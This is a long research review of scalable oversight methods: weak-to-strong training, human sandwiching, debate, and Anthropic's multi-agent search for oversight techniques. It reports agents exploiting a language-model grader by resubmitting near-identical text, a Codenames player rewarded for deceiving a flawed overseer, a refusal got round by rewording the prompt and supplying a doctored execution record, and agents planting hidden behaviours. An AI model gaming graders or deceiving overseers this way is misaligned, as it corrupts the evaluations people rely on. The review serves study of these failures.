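Poorly tuned baselines make a search look better than it is, because an agent tunes settings constantly. Suppose a baseline has a PGR of 0.10 with its default settings and 0.25 after someone tunes the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An agent starts from this baseline, tunes the same settings over 40 runs, adds a new term to the training objective and reaches 0.30. The new method seems to add 0.20 to the untuned baseline, but it adds only 0.05 to the tuned one, which could easily be noise on a test set of 1,000 questions.

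Two people tuned the baselines for seven days, which is a serious effort but much less than 800 hours of work by agents with unlimited submissions. A fairer comparison would give a group of agents the same hours and the same scoring server, but allow them only to tune the baselines. Any advantage the searching agents had over that group would have to come from their ideas. The five baselines also leave out the confidence term, which was the best method Burns and colleagues found for language tasks. It may not have helped a student this small, but it would have been easy to try.

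### What the testbed leaves out

Burns and colleagues warned that future models may imitate their supervisors' errors more easily than today's models do. They tested how much this matters by comparing sets of weak labels that had the same accuracy but different mistakes.

One experiment used a supervisor whose predictions the student could reproduce exactly. The supervisor used only some of the student's features for each science question. The student did little better than its supervisor. But when the student was trained on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels. Random mistakes follow no rule that a student could learn, so with enough data the correct answers are still the clearest pattern. If the mistakes follow a rule, such as always preferring the longer reply, the student can learn that rule instead.

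They also tried an extreme case on their language tasks, adding the weak supervisor's answer to the text of each question so that the student could imitate its supervisor by copying. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 for plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. No real supervisor's errors would be this easy to copy, but a model that can predict human judgements almost perfectly would be in a similar position, and the confidence term offered little protection. A testbed builder could run the same check on any method that an agent finds, since it only requires adding a sentence to each question.

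Burns and colleagues also warn that answers may already be in the student's pretraining data. They think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text included questions similar to those in one of their science datasets. Wen, Qiu and colleagues made sure that a model could not solve their datasets by memorizing pretraining data, but a student that has never seen a particular math problem has still read many worked solutions and many arguments about whether those solutions were right.

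Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this advantage, in which AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, the best student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore draw out an ability that the student never saw demonstrated in pretraining. This is encouraging, but people find it easy to recognise objects in photographs, and it is unclear how far the result extends to judging complicated code or research.

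A testbed also needs gold labels, so it can include only tasks whose right answer someone can establish, for example by rating replies, checking a final number or running a program. People can already grade most of these tasks. In one exception, Wen, Ankner and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Human annotators were right on 60% of the test examples, while a model trained with unsupervised elicitation was right on 80%, as good as one trained on gold labels. The experimenters could grade this superhuman performance because the bloggers had reported their own gender. A testbed could use other tasks where the answer is on record but people cannot judge it themselves. However, no such record exists for whether a research plan is sound or whether an AI system's explanation of its own behaviour is honest, and people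 will need scalable oversight for questions like these.

Standard datasets with known answers may be unrealistically tidy. Canavan and colleagues argue that these datasets often share three features: nothing in the data is more noticeable to the model than whether a statement is true, the training set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each feature and tested several methods for getting accurate answers from Llama models without reliable labels. Some methods used prompts, and others trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations.

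When the experimenters added a note to math questions saying that some character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but almost all gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The chat testbed of Wen, Qiu and colleagues covers part of this problem, because RM-Bench includes wrong replies in an attractive style, but it does not cover distracting features that the experimenters have failed to notice.

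Equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples block a shortcut in a testbed, but many real uses of oversight are far less balanced. Someone checking an AI system's code for sabotage would expect nearly all of it to be harmless. Canavan and colleagues trained their methods on computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, then measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing would give 0.5. Only one method exceeded 0.75. It learned from a separate set of easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. A weak-to-strong testbed that included data like this would also need a different score, because a model that approved everything would be 99% accurate on data that is 99% safe. The ranking measure could replace accuracy in the PGR formula.

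For the last feature, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. The methods they tested were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the math. A testbed with a gold label for every item cannot detect this failure, because it has no questions the student should leave undecided. Canavan and colleagues did not test any weak-to-strong methods, so their results are a reason to include such data in a testbed but do not show how much PGR's performance would drop.

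Finally, all three tasks only involve judging answers. Developers would want to use a good judge as a reward model, training an assistant to produce whatever it rates highly, but this would also reward answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. A high PGR on a fixed test set does not show that a judge would stay accurate during this training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model that had no human labels. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding. Running a full round of reinforcement learning for every idea would make an agent's search far slower, so this test is more practical for a few finished methods than as the score that guides the search.

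## Sandwiching with people or handicapped models as the weak supervisor

In the testbed of Wen and colleagues, a small model supplies labels, and an oversight method is a way of training on those labels. When the weak supervisor is a person, the method is usually a procedure for using the strong model that sets what the person may ask, what the model must show, how long the person has, and how the experimenter combines several people's opinions. The strong model often stays unchanged, and the score is the share of questions that people answer correctly using the procedure.

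People are also harder to reuse than models. An experimenter can restart a small model from the same saved weights for every run, but a person who has spent a week questioning an assistant under one procedure takes that experience into the next. A fair comparison needs new people each time, or a careful ordering of the conditions.

### The first experiment with people

Bowman and colleagues chose two sets of multiple-choice questions on which they expected their assistant to beat unaided people but still make frequent mistakes. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to depend on the model to find things in the story. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

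Surge AI, a data-labelling company, hired ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything, and they could reset the conversation when they suspected it was repeating an earlier mistake. Participants on MMLU learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions before asking for an answer, or put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question.

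One person in each group did much better unaided than the other four, with 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model's best result, so the model had little to offer them and the team left them out. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help. The results for the other eight were:

| Condition (accuracy, %) | MMLU | QuALITY |
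|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted votes | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Assisted participants beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks. With unaided people as the weak supervisor and the expert estimates as the ceiling, PGR would be 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. The MMLU ceiling is a guess at what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY ceiling comes from people with no time limit, whereas in weak-to-strong training the ceiling would come from the model itself.

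The participants were also too confident. With the assistant, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, although they were right only 75% of the time. When the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. If a developer trained a model on only these answers, about one in five labels would still be wrong.

Bowman and colleagues departed from their own design by showing participants the correct answer after each question. They wanted people to see which strategies worked and to try new ones. Participants seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But the feedback removed a difficult part of the real problem, which is that supervisors have to decide for themselves whether their method is reliable enough to use.

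### When the supervisor just copies the model

A person can beat both the model and their own unaided score without checking anything the model says, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI, 2026) that this strategy probably contributed to the gain on MMLU.

They reanalysed the original conversations. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and accuracy was highest when participants sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If cross-examination were the source of the gain, one might expect longer conversations to do better. However, people may talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same correlation even if the talking helped, so the reanalysis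 makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

By a rough calculation, the strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. The questions had four options, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, as the unaided participants did. If this person instead copied the model on the questions they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those, as it was overall, they would score 43% + 0.57 × 57%, or about 75.5%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%. Assuming the model was right on 57% of those questions is generous, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too.

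On QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, compared with the 76.8% that participants achieved. With 100 questions, this difference is weak evidence, but it fits what participants described. They asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it, which let them check the model against the text. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on this task.

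The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions, and a person feels sure about 43% of them and is right on 90% of those. Copying the model every time scores 95%, while using the person's answers when they feel sure and the model's otherwise scores about 93%. The person also catches none of the model's mistakes on the other questions, because they accept its answers there.

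Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects so that participants would rarely know the answers already. Every question had two options, and participants could score 75% by always copying the model's answer.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw arguments the model had written for both options. People who saw no arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. People who saw the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model.

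The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%, so neither did better than simply copying GPT-4's answers would have.

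When GPT-4's answer was wrong, doing research often made participants more confident in it. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version, adds a group of ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points in this group, compared with 4 to 6 points among people who saw GPT-4's answer. We would expect this pattern if the AI's answer drew most people to the same conclusions, including the few who could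 have done better alone.

### What one score costs

| Experiment | People | Answers | Time per answer | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY with the model | 5 | 500 | Up to 5 minutes | At least $20 an hour |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | 192 | 768 | About 7 minutes | £18.16 a person, including training and tests |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | 106 | 5,088 | About 20 minutes | $17.50 an answer, plus bonuses |

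The main experiment cost about $89,000 in basic pay and took up to 1,700 hours of research to compare two procedures. Each group spent around 850 hours, more than the 800 hours that Anthropic's nine agents spent in total on their search. If an automated researcher proposed 100 procedures and tested each on a group of this size, basic pay would be about $4.5 million.

The experiment also had limited precision. Recchia and colleagues chose its size to give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points. A procedure that raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points would probably have been indistinguishable from noise, but a search usually accumulates gains of this size.

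### Debates about code for people who cannot program

In most early experiments on debate, the debaters could read a story and the judge could see only quotations from it. This information gap is easy to create, but people overseeing a superhuman system would also understand less than the system does. Researchers at New York University tried to create a gap in understanding by asking people with no programming experience to judge arguments about code.

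Each question showed a function, an input and two possible outputs, one of which GPT-4 had made up. In a debate, each output had a model arguing for it. In *consultancy*, the usual comparison, the experimenters assign a single model one answer to argue for, and half the time it is the wrong one. The team hired five judges, who could also use a search engine, and ran two pilots of ten debates and ten consultancies each. The first used fairly easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus.

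The researchers then dropped the project in that form. The models could not argue competently for a wrong answer on easy problems, and on hard ones both sides made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help when a prompt hinted at deception, so the team removed that language and gave the dishonest model a doctored record of the program running. That model still made obvious errors.

Judges did well in consultancy, where they heard from a single consultant who was wrong half the time. They should have done badly if a dishonest expert can fool a non-expert. The researchers concluded that the experiment had not created the gap they wanted to study, so it gave little evidence for or against debate. Ten debates were also too few for a precise score, since the standard error on ten yes-or-no results is around 15 percentage points.

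### Models in the place of people

Artificial sandwiching, which replaces the person with a model, lets an experimenter test a new procedure in hours. But if the two models differ only in ability, the weak one does best by copying the strong one's answer. To make oversight necessary, the experimenter has to give the strong model some reason to be wrong or misleading.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue assigned sides as debater and consultant. They used four models as judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine datasets and scored the judges against known answers. On three reading tasks, they hid the article from the judge, who saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. On the other tasks, which covered mathematics,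 logic, science, general knowledge and questions with images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that experiments with human judges have found the same when the consultant is wrong half the time. It also notes that many human errors in consultancy happen because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. But a judge who always believes such a consultant scores 50%, so consultancy is a weak baseline.

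A harder test is whether debate beats a judge who answers without help. On the reading tasks, debate beat this baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B, though every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On the text tasks without a hidden article, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant one, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without debate. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative about oversight.

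Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose its own side, which is closer to how people use AI. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it prefers. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images, so a judge who always agreed with it would match those scores. The weak judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In *open debate*, a second model argues for the other answer. The judges did much better than in open consultancy when the first model was wrong, and somewhat worse when it was right.

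Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a strong model is right 84% of the time, and a new procedure makes the judge 20 points more accurate when the model is wrong and 4 points less accurate when it is right. The judge gains 3.2 points overall and loses 3.4, so the total hardly changes, even though the judge has become much better at catching the model's mistakes, which is the purpose of oversight. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern with people in the preliminary experiment, where showing arguments for both options raised accuracy on questions that the model got wrong, but not significantly overall.

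Their paper says they knew of no published test in which an oversight procedure with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. Open consultancy is a demanding baseline, and a search that compares its methods only with assigned-side consultancy would skip that comparison.

Most of the other settings that Kenton and colleagues varied made little difference. Judges did no better when debates ran for three rounds instead of one, when the prompt included example questions, or when debaters chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Asking judges to reason before answering either made no difference or made them do worse. An automated researcher would probably try these changes early. With 128 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of 4 points, so an agent tuning these settings on one dataset would mostly be picking the ones that scored well by chance.

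Kenton and colleagues only prompted their debaters, whereas the theoretical case for debate concerns debaters trained to win. The models they used had also been trained to be honest, which may have made the dishonest side unusually weak, as in the pilots at New York University.

### Supervisors with known flaws

Another study used a simplified version of the word game Codenames and made the strong model try to deceive its supervisor. The player sees six good words and four bad words and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The player's true score is the number of good words picked before that.

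The player was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained by reinforcement learning on scores from an overseer. The overseer was a short program that could compare how close two words were to the clue, and the researchers gave it deliberate flaws, such as failing to check some of the bad words. They compared three procedures:

- In the basic procedure, the overseer estimates the score itself, so it has to check every word.
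- In consultancy, the player lists the words it is aiming for, and the overseer only decides whether the program will pick them all. This helps an overseer that would not go through the good words.
- In critique, a second model claims that some bad word will come before one of the targets, and the overseer checks that claim. This helps an overseer that would skip bad words.

The researchers then paid the player for fooling the overseer. If R_o is the overseer's reward and R_r is the reward that a flawless overseer would give, the player received

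R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r)

where α sets the strength of the incentive. With α = 0.5, a clue that both overseers rate at 3 earns 3. A clue that the flawed overseer rates at 3 and the flawless one at 2 earns 3.5, so the player does better by deceiving.

Under the basic procedure, with an overseer that ignored one of the four bad words, α = 0.375 cut the true score by about 0.65 words while the overseer's score fell by only 0.05. Consultancy was harder to exploit. The true score fell by about 0.3, for a similar change in the overseer's score, only when the overseer had a worse flaw and α was 0.75. With a flawless overseer, the basic procedure gave the best final score, about 3.3 words, compared with 3.1 for consultancy and 2.95 for critique. But critique needed only a quarter as many comparisons per clue as the basic procedure.

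The code determined in advance which flaws each procedure would fix, as the researchers acknowledge, so that part of the result is unsurprising. None of the procedures helped with an overseer that misjudged similarity itself, and human biases may be more like this flaw than like skipped words. The incentive is the more useful idea. It uses the hidden answers to make the strong model more adversarial, so a procedure that still works has passed a harder test than one tested only with cooperative models.

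### Which of these an agent could search

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let AI agents revise a debate, critique or judging procedure in response to hidden-label scores. Recchia and colleagues did something similar when they prompted GPT-3.5 to imitate the questioning strategies of each of their 192 participants and scored each imitation on 72 new questions. They hoped to beat the 75% that the model scored alone by 10 points. The best imitation reached 84.9%, but the standard error on 72 questions is about 5 points, so the best of 192 could easily score this high by luck. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the research of their two best participants, and this did no better than asking the model directly.

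An agent could run a similar search with model judges today. A debate with two debaters and three rounds takes seven model calls, including the verdict, so scoring a procedure on 128 questions takes about 900 calls. The search would need to hide the gold labels from the agent, as in weak-to-strong training, and follow two further rules.

The agent must not be able to tell the judge the answers. An agent that knows more than the judge could write facts about the test subjects into the judge's instructions, which would raise the judge's score without improving oversight. This would break Cotra's condition that experts stay out of the process. One safeguard is to finalize the instructions before drawing the test questions from subjects the agent has not seen.

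The score also has to discourage the judge from simply copying the strong model. An agent rewarded for overall accuracy could tell the judge to accept the strong model's answer every time, which would score about 84% or better on the text questions of Kenton and colleagues. To prevent this, the experimenter could score the judge separately on questions that the strong model gets wrong, or train the strong model to deceive. Assigning the strong model the wrong answer half the time also works, but it may favour procedures that make judges too suspicious of a model that is usually right.

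A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test for this, using long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with the errors in the flawed ones marked by experts. Models that do badly on one of the datasets can act as judges for models that do better. An experimenter can then score whether the judge found the actual error, which it could not do by copying a verdict. But another model decides whether the judge's description of the error matches the expert's, so an agent could learn to exploit that grader.

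| Weak supervisor | What one score takes | Could agents search over it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model judging a debate, critique or chat | Hundreds or thousands of model calls | Yes, with hidden labels and a score that discourages copying |
| Smaller model that must find the error | The same, plus a grading model | Yes, but they might exploit the grader |
| Program with a deliberate flaw | A reinforcement learning run on a small model | Yes, but only for flaws that someone has programmed |
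| Model judge whose verdicts train the debaters | A training run for each procedure | Slowly, so it suits a few finalists |
| People questioning a fixed model | Tens or hundreds of paid hours | No, except as a final test |
| People training a model, with experts grading it | Many more paid hours, plus the experts' time | No |

Setups with model judges could narrow hundreds of procedures down to two or three for people to test. This would work only if model judges and people rank procedures in roughly the same order. Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, and they say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow and accurately judge arguments made by superhuman AI.

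## Running the search: Anthropic's nine-agent experiment

Anthropic's search for weak-to-strong methods cost about $18,000, roughly a fifth of what Recchia and colleagues paid people to compare two procedures. It is still the main published case of AI agents searching for oversight methods.

### How the loop worked

Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, in parallel. Each copy worked in its own sandbox, which contained the baselines the researchers had already tuned and code for training and running models. The agents had tools to send predictions to the scoring server, read and write on a shared forum, and upload or download code. The forum and the code store were kept outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete the records by accident. The researchers launched the agents and watched them through a dashboard.

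Nobody prescribed an order of work. As an illustration, an agent with the suggestion to reweight the training data might go through a cycle like this:

1. It forms a hypothesis, for instance that the supervisor's confident labels deserve more weight.
2. It looks for a cheap check, such as whether the strong model's own guesses agree more often with the confident labels than with the others.
3. If the check goes well, it trains the student and has it predict the test answers.
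4. It sends the predictions to the server, which returns a PGR.
5. It posts the result on the forum, uploads the code, and uses the score and the training logs to decide what to try next. The other eight agents can now build on its work.

### What 0.97 against 0.23 can show

After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97 on the chat data. The two authors who spent a week tuning the baselines had reached 0.23. Press coverage, such as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, presented the comparison as a clear win for the agents. Computing and model use cost about $22 per agent-hour.

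The two researchers tuned existing methods, however, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started from the researchers' code, so they benefited from that week of human work, and they had unlimited submissions. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total.

The agents may not have been much cheaper either. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers in their own study $150 an hour. At that rate, 112 hours of human work would cost $16,800, close to the agents' whole bill, although only the agents' figure includes computing. The agents worked about seven times as many hours in less calendar time. A stricter test would give people 800 hours and the same freedom to invent, which would cost $120,000 in pay.

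The 0.97 is the best of many scores, so luck could easily account for part of it. The agents had time for around 400 runs if each trained one model at a time. Suppose all 400 methods had a true PGR of 0.23 and their scores varied by chance with a standard error of 0.13, as in the earlier example with 1,000 test questions. The best would then score about 0.6, so this kind of luck can't explain the result on its own.

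The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues compared agents and people differently. It asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures for which people proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score. They also say that the agents' result is biased upwards because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

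In April people refined other people's ideas, and in August they proposed their own but could not refine them. No published experiment has let people do both for as long as the agents did. The April result shows that agents with a good score to optimize can far outperform two people who spend a week tuning known methods, but only on the chat data. The best method did less well on coding, and a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain.

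### Different starting points

Nine copies of the same model, given the same prompt, are likely to start with the same ideas, so Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction. According to Anthropic, they suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another think about reweighting the data. They then ran a second team of nine without directions.

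The team with directions improved faster and finished higher. The agents in the other team soon settled on similar ideas, but they still reached a PGR a little below 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. So roughly half of the improvement over the baseline, or slightly more, came without any human suggestion about where to look.

In *Import AI 454* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human played in the work. The second team's result suggests that this role was smaller than he implies. People contributed more by choosing the problem, models, data and score, and by disqualifying entries that involved cheating.

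The comparison has one team of nine agents per condition. Agents on the same team read each other's posts and copied each other's code, so one agent's lucky discovery could improve the whole team's results. Each condition is therefore better treated as one observation than as nine.

### Measuring the diversity of ideas

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the team without directions did worse because its agents were all trying the same things. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, among them self-training (the student learns from its own predictions), ensembles (several models vote), data filtering, curricula, and methods that use the model's internals. At each step of the search, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the active agents were working in:

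H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i, and the sum runs over the families in use. The entropy is zero when every agent works in the same family, and it grows as the agents spread out. For nine agents:

| What the nine agents are doing | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All on self-training | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
| Six on self-training, two on ensembles, one on distillation | 0.390 + 0.482 + 0.352 | 1.22 bits |
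| Two on each of three families, one on each of three others | 3 × 0.482 + 3 × 0.352 | 2.50 bits |
| Each on a different family | 9 × 0.352 | 3.17 bits |

Two raised to the power of the entropy is the number of equally popular families that would give the same entropy. This is about 2.3 families for the second row and 5.7 for the third. With nine agents, the entropy cannot exceed 3.17 bits, although eleven families would allow 3.46.

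By this measure, the team with directions stayed diverse, while the other team quickly converged on a few families such as self-training. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, because an agent told to start with interpretability tools begins in a different family from one told to start with reweighting. It is more informative that the agents with directions did not converge later, although they could all see which methods were scoring well.

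The measure is also coarse, since two self-training methods can have little in common. The uncertainty estimates come from resampling individual agents, so they leave out how much a whole team's behaviour would change from one run to the next.

Even with a perfect measure, the experiment could not show that diversity caused the higher score. The team with directions also had nine hints that the other team lacked, and some of those hints may have raised the score on their own. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving all nine hints to every agent in one team and a single hint to each agent in another.

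### The August study found little benefit from breadth

Chen and colleagues measured diversity in a similar way with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five agents worked on one of ten failures for up to 48 hours. For each failure, the researchers sorted the proposed methods into seven to ten families taken from the literature and calculated the entropy over 41 neighbouring methods at a time. They divided this by the highest possible entropy to get a figure between 0 and 1 that they could average over the ten failures.

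This figure stayed near 0.5 and drifted slightly down while the scores kept rising. Most teams came to rely on one kind of method. On power seeking, 95% of all proposals used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the agents explored was not related to how well they did.

Scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run, and the researchers remark that the productive part of a run is its exploratory phase. But average diversity was nearly the same later on, so scores may have risen early only because easy improvements come first.

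A more direct test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of team, seven times each. In the first, all five agents started from the same human-written idea. In the second, each agent started from a different one, and in the third, the agents had no human idea. Teams with five different ideas searched more broadly at first (1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. The teams with no human idea scored highest, but the scores were too close to tell the three kinds apart.

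In a larger comparison over seven failures, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. The researchers also ran two searches in which an agent could train a method only if another model judged it surprising enough. This search scored better than an ordinary one on sycophancy and the same on power seeking. In separate audits, where a model played a difficult user, the surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

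With seven runs of each kind, the jailbreak test is stronger evidence than the April comparison, but the two tested different things. The human ideas in August were complete proposals with a training objective and a data recipe, whereas the April directions were hints that left the agent to find a method. The August agents also began by surveying the literature on their problem, which for jailbreaks already contains methods that work. On the April testbed, most known methods had a PGR of around 0.2, so an agent that followed the literature had less reason to expect success.

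A study of other machine-learning problems fits this explanation. Zou, Lam and colleagues (*FML-bench*, 2026) gave six research agents the same language model, the same code editor and the same 100 attempts on 18 tasks, so that the agents differed only in how they searched. A simple program that keeps a change only if it improves the score had an average improvement of 0.192 on a common scale, compared with 0.193 for the best agent, which explores a branching tree of ideas. The variety of solutions an agent tried was not significantly associated with its final result.

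The simple program did best on tasks where small changes often helped. On tasks where most changes failed, it stalled and broader searches did better. An agent that began simply and broadened its search when progress stopped beat all six. So different directions may have helped in April because good changes were rare. A count of how often a typical change raised PGR on the chat data would test this, but nobody has published one.

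### How much structure to give the agents

Wen and colleagues also report several comparisons made while developing the system, which they call preliminary. The patterns held over many development runs, but they did not confirm them at full scale. Anthropic's announcement repeats one of these findings, that a fixed workflow badly hurt progress, without this warning.

The fixed workflow made agents propose ideas, plan, write the code, run a quick test, train fully, analyse the results and start again. Even when an idea depended on an untested assumption, they still had to plan and start a full training run. Agents without a workflow tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment.

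Giving the agents ideas written in advance worked much worse than giving them vague directions. Claude produced a large pool of specific proposals before the search began, and too many of them were variations on self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced this bias but did not remove it. Many proposals also sounded well founded but failed, and agents committed to them wasted computing time they could have moved elsewhere after the first bad results.

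The team also came to prefer letting agents choose their own next experiment to using evolutionary search, in which a program picks ideas by their PGR and alters them to make new ones. Such a program can keep the search diverse by favouring neglected directions, but its only information about how a method performed is the score. If a method gets a negative PGR because training was numerically unstable, the program may drop the whole direction, while an agent can read the logs, lower the learning rate and try again. Zou and colleagues' evolutionary agent ranked in the middle of their six agents. It tried the most distinct solutions but stayed closest to its starting code, which is at least consistent with this account.

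The last comparison was between ways for agents to read each other's findings. Putting a copy of all the findings in every sandbox worked better than a database with keyword search or a remote search tool. The remote tool did worse because the agents' queries were little more than keywords. With a local copy, they could browse and sometimes found useful results they would not have known to search for.

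Sharing probably makes the ideas converge as well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a report on similar experiments at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that abandoned its own run to copy a competitor with a better score. Chen and colleagues tested the value of sharing by removing the forum from a search on sycophancy. The best method then closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% for the complete system. But removing internet access while keeping a stored literature survey raised the figure to 29.4%. Losing the internet is unlikely to help that much. Each condition was run only once, and the researchers say that repeats of one condition differed by more than the differences between conditions.

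The August system gave its agents much more structure than the April system did. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitoring model had to approve the code. Chen and colleagues did not test the agents without these steps. The steps leave a record that a person can read and check, so a developer might reasonably accept them even if they slow the search and lead to lower scores.

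### How long to keep searching

Gains shrink as a search goes on. In a week-long run by Chen and colleagues, twelve agents trained a 72-billion-parameter model against ten failures at once. They found their best method by the third day, and none of the 112 submissions in the last 80 hours beat it. With a 32-billion-parameter model, they reached about four-fifths of their final score after a day, though small improvements continued until 15 hours before the end.

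A long search might also raise its score only by adding more and more tricks, which would make the result harder to reproduce elsewhere. Wen and colleagues checked for this by tracking Claude's rating of the code's complexity, the number of lines of code, and the number of lines in a pseudocode summary. Complexity rose along with PGR early on, then stayed nearly level while PGR kept rising. In the August study, complexity increased throughout every run, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones scored little or no better.

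### Reruns

As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a rerun of the April experiment on the released testbed, and there seem to be no published results for newer models on the same problem. Anthropic's August study comes closest, with a newer model but different tasks.

The most similar experiments from outside Anthropic are Arcadia Impact's. They used four to six Claude agents, a shared leaderboard and a hidden score, and the team repeated two of its three tasks. In one, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that it survived later training. Both times, the agents noticed that the score had already reached its maximum and built harder tests of their own. In the other, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that a language model graded. They mostly resubmitted nearly identical text to exploit the grader's inconsistency, and did so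 again when the team used another Claude model, a longer run and a different number of agents.

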